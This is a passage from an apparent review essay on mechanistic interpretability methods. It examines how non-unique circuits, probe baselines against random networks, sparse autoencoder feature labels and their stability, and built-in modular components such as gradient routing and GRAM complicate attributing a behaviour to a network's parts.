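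Preferring smaller circuits does not necessarily narrow the choice to one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, combines the outputs of six parts by XOR.

| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. The part v₁ alone also outputs x₂, as does the pair v₂ and v₄. The trio v₁, v₂ and v₃ works too. Removing any one of its parts breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not. A search that deletes one part at a time can therefore stop at the trio and miss the smaller circuit inside it. Hadad and colleagues call the trio "locally minimal" and reserve "cardinally minimal" for v₁, the smallest circuit. The pair falls between the two, because no smaller selection from it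 works but v₁ is smaller.

Whether having several explanations is a problem depends on what they are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network's answers may not care which of 85 circuits she uses. But the choice matters when crediting a behaviour to a particular component, because any other component that passes the same test is a competing candidate.

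### Two subgraphs for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in a real language model, GPT-2 small. They ran DiscoGP once, then again with a penalty for reusing the edges it had already chosen. They tested whether each subgraph could do the task alone by setting the contribution of every other edge to zero.

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
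| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. For eight other tasks, mostly in grammar, pairs of subgraphs were 91% to 100% accurate and overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues understate the agreement between A and B when they describe these overlaps as close to what chance would produce. Two random subgraphs of the same sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46 edges. A and B share twice as many, even though the search penalised sharing.

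The common part is clearer when the search runs many times. In 20 runs with the penalty, the subgraphs averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. All 20 contained the same 11 edges, which alone gave more than 90% accuracy, whereas 20 random subgraphs of that size would almost certainly have no edges in common. The 20 subgraphs from the search used 7,382 different edges in total, about half the 14,300 that random choices would cover. The searches returned to the same region of the network, which would not happen if any thousand edges would work.

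Chen and colleagues also use a version of the counting argument to prove that there will be more than one accurate subgraph. If there are more subgraphs than distinguishable effects on the output, two of them must have nearly the same effect. However, those two could both be inaccurate. To conclude that both are accurate, the theorem assumes that pruning changes the logits too little to alter any answer, which is most of what needed proving. The proof also uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has only 156 edges. That graph has at most 2^156 subgraphs, too few for the counting step to work with 1,000 prompts.

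### Working alone and working in the model

Removing A from the model leaves 31,333 edges, including 1,193 of B's 1,289, but accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. It should have stayed high if B were a second route that could do the task whenever A was missing. Removing B instead has the same effect, even though 1,062 of A's edges remain.

Chen and colleagues' search partly explains the low accuracy, because DiscoGP selects for subgraphs whose removal leaves the model near chance. How removing A causes the failure is still unclear. B may fail because it needs some of the 96 edges removed with A, or because it can do the task only when the other 30,000 edges are switched off.

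The toy network of Hadad and colleagues shows that a circuit can depend on other components being inactive. On its own, v₁ always gives the right answer, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. If we remove v₁ from the full network, v₂ and v₄ remain, but v₃ and v₅ cancel them, so the output is 0 for every input and is right only half the time. Removing v₂ and v₄ instead has the same result. Each circuit therefore seems essential to the whole network, although the two share no components and neither can replace the other.

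Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations for GPT-2 small by removing only the 1,062 edges that belong to A but not to B, leaving B complete. If accuracy recovered, most of the damage would have come from removing the edges that A and B share. If it stayed near 50%, B would be unable to do the task alongside the remaining edges. Researchers could also remove random sets of 1,062 edges to measure how much damage comes from cutting that many edges, whichever ones they are.

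Chen and colleagues' experiments do not establish their conclusion that the competing subgraphs are "already present and active during standard model operation". Running A alone shows that it can do the task when every other edge contributes zero, which never happens in ordinary use. Removing A shows that the intact model depends on something in A. Both can be true even if the model normally reaches its answer by a different computation from the one A performs alone.

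This gap is easier to see in the smallest subgraph they found, which has three edges and scores 86.7% by itself. They reached it by testing smaller selections of the 11 common edges. The three edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Yet head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally work against the correct name.

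The wiring suggests how the chain gets the right answer. An attention head's query and key inputs determine where it attends, and in the three-edge subgraph those inputs receive nothing. The head should therefore attend equally to every token and lower each name's score each time the name occurs. The repeated name occurs twice, so its score should fall further, leaving the other name with the higher score. If this is right, the head solves the task in isolation in a way that differs from its usual role in the model.

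No single one of the three edges is indispensable. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of them from the otherwise intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange because the edges form a chain, which removing one edge already breaks. The further damage from removing a second must come from whatever else those edges carry.

A working circuit is harder to find when all three components are excluded. When Chen and colleagues barred them from the search, they found no subgraph that scored above 80% on the full task. They found accurate subgraphs only after splitting the prompts into two groups according to the order of the names. Within each group, the correct name is always in the same position, so a subgraph could succeed by choosing a name by its position, without detecting which name occurs twice. These subgraphs are therefore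 weak evidence that the model could do the original task without the three components.

### Different subgraphs, one computation

In a paper from June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues question whether different subgraphs mean different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a sequence of random words appears twice and the model has to supply the next word in the second copy. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in each of five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave them 75 circuits.

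Even searches within the same frequency band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges turned up in all three searches. Yet a circuit from one search did just as well on the prompts from another. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one band, but they helped almost as much on the other bands, so they don't show that the model has separate components for rare words. When the researchers added these edges to the ones common to all conditions, accuracy in the largest model rose by 76 percentage points on the band where they had found the edges and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point.

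In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover 99% of the circuits' accuracy. These edges included parts of a known copying mechanism, in which heads that attend to the previous token feed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In the one-billion-parameter model, every induction head was in the core common to all five conditions.

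Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to greedy pruning. If any one of several edges can be removed while the others remain, the algorithm has to delete some and keep some, and small differences in the prompts can determine which it keeps. The researchers distinguish noise in the search, the existence of several adequate subgraphs, and real redundancy, where the model has independent routes to the answer. They have good evidence for the first two but acknowledge that they have not demonstrated redundancy.

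Another of their experiments is less convincing. They replaced the model's activations on words from one frequency band with its activations on words from another, and the output changed to match at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. In most of the models, they made the swap at or near the last layer, at the position where the model was about to answer. The residual stream there already holds the answer, so copying those activations would transfer the answer no matter how the model had computed it.

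They also show how a lenient test can make an incomplete circuit pass. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But many researchers score a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges the search rejected. Scoring the common edges this way raises their accuracy by 85 percentage points.

The two papers agree that a search can return many accurate subgraphs, but differ mainly over what to call a mechanism. Chen and colleagues compare which edges A and B use, but this does not establish that A and B calculate different intermediate results. Whether an attribution has competing alternatives depends on how much detail it includes. Other sets of edges compete with the claim "these 1,158 edges produce the behaviour", while "induction heads copy the next word" stayed true as the edges changed.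 However, copying random words is an unusually simple task, and the model may perform other tasks in several different ways.

### Backup components

Some networks do have real redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues point to the related "hydra effect", discovered in 2023, in which ablating an important attention head or layer causes another component to compensate.

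Backups make ablation misleading even for components named in advance. A researcher who correctly predicted the three name movers and tested her prediction by removing them would have seen the logit difference fall by only 5%, and might have given up on a good hypothesis. To avoid this, she would have to measure the name movers' direct effect on the output or ablate the backups as well.

Removing either subgraph, A or B, destroys the behaviour, so the two do not behave like a component and its backup. Removing the name movers, by contrast, leaves the behaviour almost intact.

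### How often alternatives exist in trained models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured alternatives on a smaller scale, which allowed an exhaustive test. The study used questions that require two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons, in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters.

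Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never did. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Cases in which all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, cases with two separate subsets that each did so |
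|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Alternatives were more common when the correct answer had a smaller lead over the intermediate answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's logit was less than 4 above the intermediate answer's, and in 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after looking at the results for one model. The figures also count only alternatives among the 12 selected neurons.

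Unlike A and B, which are different ways to produce a correct answer, these alternatives are different ways to disrupt it. Two separate groups of neurons that can each change an answer are not necessarily two mechanisms. The neurons' effects are roughly additive, so when the correct answer has only a small lead, any of several small groups can overcome that lead. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

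Finding that a component has more effect than random neurons is also not enough to show what it does. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have been supplying the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

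### Several candidates or any candidate

"Anything passes" could mean that nearly every candidate in a network passes, or that nearly every network contains some candidate that passes. Comparisons with random candidates can rule out only the first claim. Each of Bayat Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and more than 99% of the XOR network's subgraphs failed. In both cases the standard was hard to meet, even though several candidates met it.

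A search can find a subnetwork of an untrained image classifier that recognises photographs, even though a random subnetwork would almost certainly fail. With 2⁷²⁰⁰ candidates to choose from, a search can succeed every time even if passing candidates are extremely rare. To find out whether this happens with IOI circuits, researchers would have to run the same search on a GPT-2 small with random weights, allowing the same number of edges and using the same prompts. If that search also succeeded, the accuracy of A and B would be no evidence that training had given the model either circuit.

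If two subgraphs, A and B, reproduce a network's behaviour equally well, there is no reason to credit one over the other, even if one researcher registered A in advance and another registered B. To decide between them, the researchers would need a test on which A and B give different results, such as removing the edges that belong to only one of them.

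## Whether feature labels and probes can fail

Circuit researchers start from a behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. Researchers who use probes and sparse autoencoders start from the activations and ask what they represent. They name a probe's concept before training the probe, but label a sparse autoencoder's features only after training it. Probes would be safer than sparse autoencoders if naming a concept in advance protected researchers from false findings.

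### What a probe can learn by itself

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a network, saves one layer's activations for every word, and pairs them with the correct tags. She then trains a small classifier to predict the tag from the activations, and measures its accuracy on other sentences. The network's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each tag as a weighted sum of the activations *h* plus a constant, and picks the tag with the highest score:

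scores = *Ah* + *b*

A more flexible probe has one or more hidden layers, which makes it a small neural network. After naming the concept, the researcher still has to choose which layer to probe and the type and size of the probe.

A probe can predict part of speech accurately because the activations encode it, or because the probe itself has learned to tag words. Activations usually reveal which word is present, so a probe could memorise that "the" is a determiner.

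Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo, the language model they studied, could not have learned these newly invented tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

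| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the largest could memorise almost any set of tags. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Linear probes were a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but considerably more selective on the second.

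*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticises the use of control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal way to solve the control task is pure memorisation. Selectivity therefore reflects differences between the two tasks as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Refit the Probe* (2026) scrambles the labels differently, by shuffling whole sequences of them among the inputs. On a parity task, where the model tracks whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at 50% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

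Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but the network may not have computed it. A control task changes only the labels, so it cannot distinguish what the layers computed from what was already present in the input words.

### Probes on networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the opposite comparison by keeping the labels and randomising the network. The randomised BERT's activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. A probe trained on the network's activations also predicted the sentiment of reviews outside its training set better than guessing would.

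The paper turns this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its accuracy. She then randomises the network's weights *B* times, trains a new probe each time, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks whose probe does at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. With 100 it is about 0.01.

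The authors applied the test, with 100 random networks, to three concepts that researchers often probe for. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. This does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. A likely reason is that the probes used activations averaged over a whole review. Even with random weights, such an average carries information about which words the review contains, and words like "awful" help a lot in predicting sentiment.

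For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and they beat random networks by much less than they beat guessing. The authors point out that the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and remains after they pass through random layers.

The third concept was the location of places. Other researchers had found that a linear probe could read latitude and longitude from a language model's activations, which suggested that the model had learned a kind of map. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. When the authors kept these embeddings and randomised only the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the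 last layer. Training had therefore taught the layers something about geography, although a probe could already read much of this information from the embeddings.

What to randomise depends on the claim. Randomising the embeddings too would have increased the trained network's advantage, but part of that advantage would have been due to the embeddings rather than the layers.

In all three cases the researchers named the concept before they trained any probes. This guards against trying many concepts until one works, but the problem was that they counted a probe as successful if it did better than guessing, which a probe can also do on a network with random weights.

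### Labels for features nobody named

A sparse autoencoder receives a layer's activations *h* and computes two things:

*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The list *z* gives the strength of each feature, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of *W*₂ is one feature's direction, so *ĥ* is a sum of the few active directions. Training adjusts the weights to bring *ĥ* close to *h*. In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the *k* largest strengths. The researcher chooses the layer, the number of features, *k* and the training text.

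There are usually too many features to label by hand. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard automated procedure. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it. Another copy of the model then reads the description and 100 test passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the proportion it gets right.

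This method is called detection. In a variant, fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) implements it, the judge predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A label can fail these tests even though someone wrote it after looking at the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports an average detection score of 0.72 for the labels in one autoencoder with about 32,000 features, where guessing would give 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

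However, a label can also pass when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In a control, they gave every token new random numbers each time it occurred, so the model could not consistently recognise a word. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

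In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. The scores separated the two versions better in the smallest model, where the random versions scored relatively low.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished the networks. They took the passages that activated a feature most and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

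entropy = −Σ *p*(token) log *p*(token)

Here *p*(token) is that token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, but tended to stay low in the random models because most of their features responded to one or a few tokens. One feature responded to "small" and another to "tasks".

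Labels for features found in a random network can be accurate, because the network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations that an autoencoder can find. An accurate label therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature. But some of the labels were wrong. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company, while its label described people or entities with authority over something. Testing that label on passages about landlords and kings would have exposed the error.

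The trained model differed from the control in combining high entropy with a good label score. Entropy alone did not separate them, because it was also high in the control, whose features mostly had poor labels. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained network. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

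Chess may be an easier case, because earlier researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words, so a sparse method can find them even in a random network.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In their mildest version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This autoencoder scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for a normal one. It also matched or came close to the normal one at isolating known concepts and editing facts.

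This version is less random than it sounds, because the constraint leaves plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction that training selects perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in the model the researchers studied, which has 2,304 activations per layer. When they froze the directions completely, the autoencoder reconstructed activations much less well, and its score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

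The fully frozen version did match the normal one on a test in which the researchers chose the concepts in advance, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review. For each concept, they picked the single feature that best separated positive from negative examples. The chosen features reached an accuracy of 0.70 with both frozen random directions and learned ones. Although the concepts came first, the researchers had 73,728 features to choose from, and a dictionary that large will contain some feature that correlates with any given concept in most cases.

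### Training the autoencoder again

A learned feature can also fail by disappearing when a researcher retrains the autoencoder from a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose retrained one on the same network, with the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two autoencoders as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the directions that read them from the activations and in the directions that write them back. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had about 131,000 features. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others.

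Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but some features that did not recur also had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably have missed the Supreme Court feature.

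Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Around half reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and features only had to match in their decoder directions.

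The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Because they were active less often, the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the model's predictions. Longer training did not eliminate them, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that features often vary between training runs because the choice of axes is arbitrary. Two autoencoders may find the same plane in the space of activations but describe it with different pairs of directions, as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles. To show that this could happen, they made artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features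 differed from run to run, but together they occupied a similar space each time. An attribution to the whole space could therefore survive retraining even when an attribution to one direction within it would not.

Retraining the autoencoder also distinguished the trained GPT-2 from a random one, which label scores could not reliably do. Few features recurred in the random network. But the network may not use a feature that recurs, since autoencoders of the same design may share the same bias. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the features, had almost no unstable features in GPT-2, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the TopK version.

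Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues criticise the standard scores more harshly, but also say their results are "not a verdict against SAEs". In their tests on artificial data, three of four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. Such low recovery is a serious problem for anyone who wants a full inventory, but less so for someone who wants to test a feature they have already found to work.

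### What a good label score leaves open

A label needs to describe when the feature is inactive as well as when it is active. *DECODE* (2026) notes that reading a feature's activating examples does not test whether an explanation is specific to them. For example, the label "words about law" might fit all 15 top passages for a feature that responds only to Supreme Court citations, and it would fail only on other legal text. If the inactive test passages come from random web pages, few will mention the law, so the label will score well.

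*SAGE* (2025) tests labels in two ways. A language model uses the label to predict activations on held-out passages, chosen to include strong, medium and weak activations. The model also writes new sentences from the label alone, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest of the original top ten examples. The label about authority would presumably have failed the second test, because few of the sentences would have contained "Stark".

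A judge can also score well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. A rule that only counted the marked tokens, and was given the number of marks in the wrong examples, was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. A simpler rule, devised after looking at the data and then frozen, again beat the language models in a preregistered test on 500 new features. These results make a high score difficult to interpret, although they do not prove that the language models relied on such cues.

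The same paper makes a better comparison by shuffling the labels among the features. On passages cut from ordinary text, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another feature's label, so the label was clearly informative.

Detection also doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructs pairs of labels that agree on which scenes activate a feature but differ on which of two scenes activates it more. A judge that predicts only whether the feature is active can't tell which label is correct.

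As with NETtalk's clusters, an accurate label or probe does not show that the network uses the information. In the extreme case of the random transformers, some features have accurate labels, but the models cannot predict text, so there is no successful prediction to credit to any feature.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore gives a label separate scores for input and output. For the input score, a language model writes five passages that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers compare the activations. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the network generates text, and a judge must use the label to pick that text out from alternatives. The label of a feature that responds to French text might score well on input but poorly on output if amplifying the feature did not make the network write in French or about France.

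Amplifying a feature can produce effects that never occur in normal use, just as a patch can activate a dormant pathway. A researcher would therefore also have to check that removing the feature during ordinary runs changes the behaviour.

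## Components fixed before the analysis

Before training a probe, researchers name only the concept they are looking for. Others fix more in advance by writing a circuit into a network's weights, reserving part of a network for one capability before training starts, choosing units with a separate test, or working out from the training data what a network ought to represent.

### Networks with a known circuit

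Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into transformer weights that carry it out. The compiler fixes each component's kind, function and location before anyone runs the model, so the programmer knows without testing which component performs each step. Researchers therefore use these models to check whether an analysis method finds the right components.

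Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, gets closer to ordinary models by training small transformers to follow a circuit chosen in advance. A network trained this way could still learn another way to compute the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also train the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the answer.

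Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model with a known circuit for the IOI task as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each method scores every edge by importance. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random edge from the circuit outranks a random edge from outside it. Guessing would give about 0.5.

They also ran the methods on ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit. In these models, they kept the top-scoring edges, from 0.1% of the model up to all of it, and measured faithfulness at each size. The circuit–model distance is the average gap between that faithfulness and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better.

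| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | GPT-2 small on IOI: circuit–model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching, edge by edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching in several steps (on activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.28 |

Activation patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it tended to rank the wrong edges above the right ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it scores each edge separately. The 0.28 shows that a method can do very well on faithfulness in one model and fail to locate the responsible edges in another, which faithfulness scores alone would not have revealed. Because the two columns describe different models, this result does not prove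 that the circuits in GPT-2 small are wrong.

### Reserving a place for a capability

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the researcher chooses only where a component will form, and training determines its mechanism. In ordinary training, an algorithm uses each example to calculate how every weight should change. In gradient routing, the researcher blocks some of these changes so that only a chosen region learns from certain examples. The whole network still helps compute the output.

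Their simplest test used an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, with a penalty that encouraged each half to specialise. Then they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but for 0–4 it produced nearly the same blurred picture each time. The separation could easily have failed, because an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits can usually reconstruct the other group well.

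A component whose location is fixed in advance can still come to represent more than the researchers specified. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the token most closely aligned with that entry, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, also ranked near the top. They call this absorption, and it is useful for removing a capability when some of the relevant data is unlabelled. But a claim registered in advance that this entry represents California would have been only partly right.

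Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into a method called GRAM. They add a small module to each MLP layer for every capability they may later want to remove. The layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m_N* *E_N*(*h*_in)

where *E*₁ is the core MLP, the other *E*s are the added modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. To ablate a capability, they set its *m* to 0.

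One experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics were chosen alphabetically, without guidance from earlier results, and each was given its own module. Performance was scored as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model had completed when it did equally well. With the "Alien Encounters" module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on those stories and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off.

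GRAM's score of 0.61 is consistent with removal, because a model that had never trained on the deadline stories scored 0.65. Such a model can still write passably about deadlines from general practice at writing stories. If the core had learned about deadlines too, GRAM's score would have stayed near 0.99. This could have happened, because the core was also allowed to learn from 30% of the batches on the four topics.

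Roland and colleagues then trained larger models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They tried to restore the removed capabilities by training briefly on about half a million tokens of the missing material. GRAM resisted this about as well as models that had never encountered the material, and better than models from which researchers had tried to erase it after training. This is strong evidence that the module is necessary for the capability. It doesn't show that the module produces the capability by itself, since the core is always running too, or explain what the module computes.

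Reserving a component for a capability also gives little evidence of where that capability would have formed in an ordinary network. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) is the clearest example. It moves hazardous knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Only designated experts learn from the hazardous text. The original experts train on general text with the designated ones switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge they already hold decays. If the method works, removing the designated experts removes the knowledge, but those experts were not responsible for it before the researchers intervened.

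Routing can also make training less efficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a successor to gradient routing, reports that a model trained with the original method was about as good at the end of training as a model trained on loosely filtered data was 20% of the way through.

### Architectures with separable parts

Other researchers want networks whose parts stay separate without anyone assigning a capability to each. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, start from generalised additive models, a type of statistical model in which each input makes its own contribution:

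*y* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f_n*(*x_n*)

Here *f*₁ is responsible for the effect of *x*₁ by construction. But the model cannot represent inputs that matter only in combination, and adding terms for combinations soon makes it hard to interpret. Seet and colleagues argue by analogy that hardware with more capable nodes and less communication between them would push networks towards separable computations. They survey hardware that might do this but do not train such a network. The closest experiment they cite penalised long connections during training, which made networks more modular with a slight loss of performance, though only on small tasks. Even in a fully localised network, someone would have to find out what each node had learned to do.

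In *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, Chindemi and Grewe (2026) propose a stricter goal, which they call "functional parameter identifiability". It requires each reusable function to stay linked to the same set of weights in different contexts. Despite its name, it isn't about whether an explanation is unique. For example, if one set of weights estimates motion, removing it should impair motion estimation in every kind of scene and leave object recognition largely intact.

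Chindemi and Grewe's example is the Vector Network, in which each layer has a dictionary of small weight matrices. For each input, the layer selects a few of these matrices, and training on that input changes only those. On tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways, Vector Networks often make much smaller errors than standard networks, sometimes ten times smaller. But Chindemi and Grewe acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that an individual matrix implements one of the task's underlying functions or keeps a stable causal role. The design fixes the kind of component in advance, but the ablations that would establish each matrix's function have not yet been done.

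### Units chosen by a separate test

Researchers can also choose components in an ordinary trained network without using the behaviour they want to explain. Neuroscientists choose brain regions in a similar way with a functional localiser, a short experiment that identifies a region by its responses before the main experiment begins. To find the brain's language network, they compare responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words.

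In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on the same 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They recorded every entry of the residual stream after each layer, or 131,072 units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and kept the 1% whose activation was most reliably stronger for sentences. This fixes both a rule for choosing the location and a rough function, "responds to language", before any ablation.

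They then ablated these units in ten of the models and, for comparison, ablated the same number of random units. Mistral-7B still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the random units, but wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing the language units. Ablating 0.125% of units, chosen by the localiser, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

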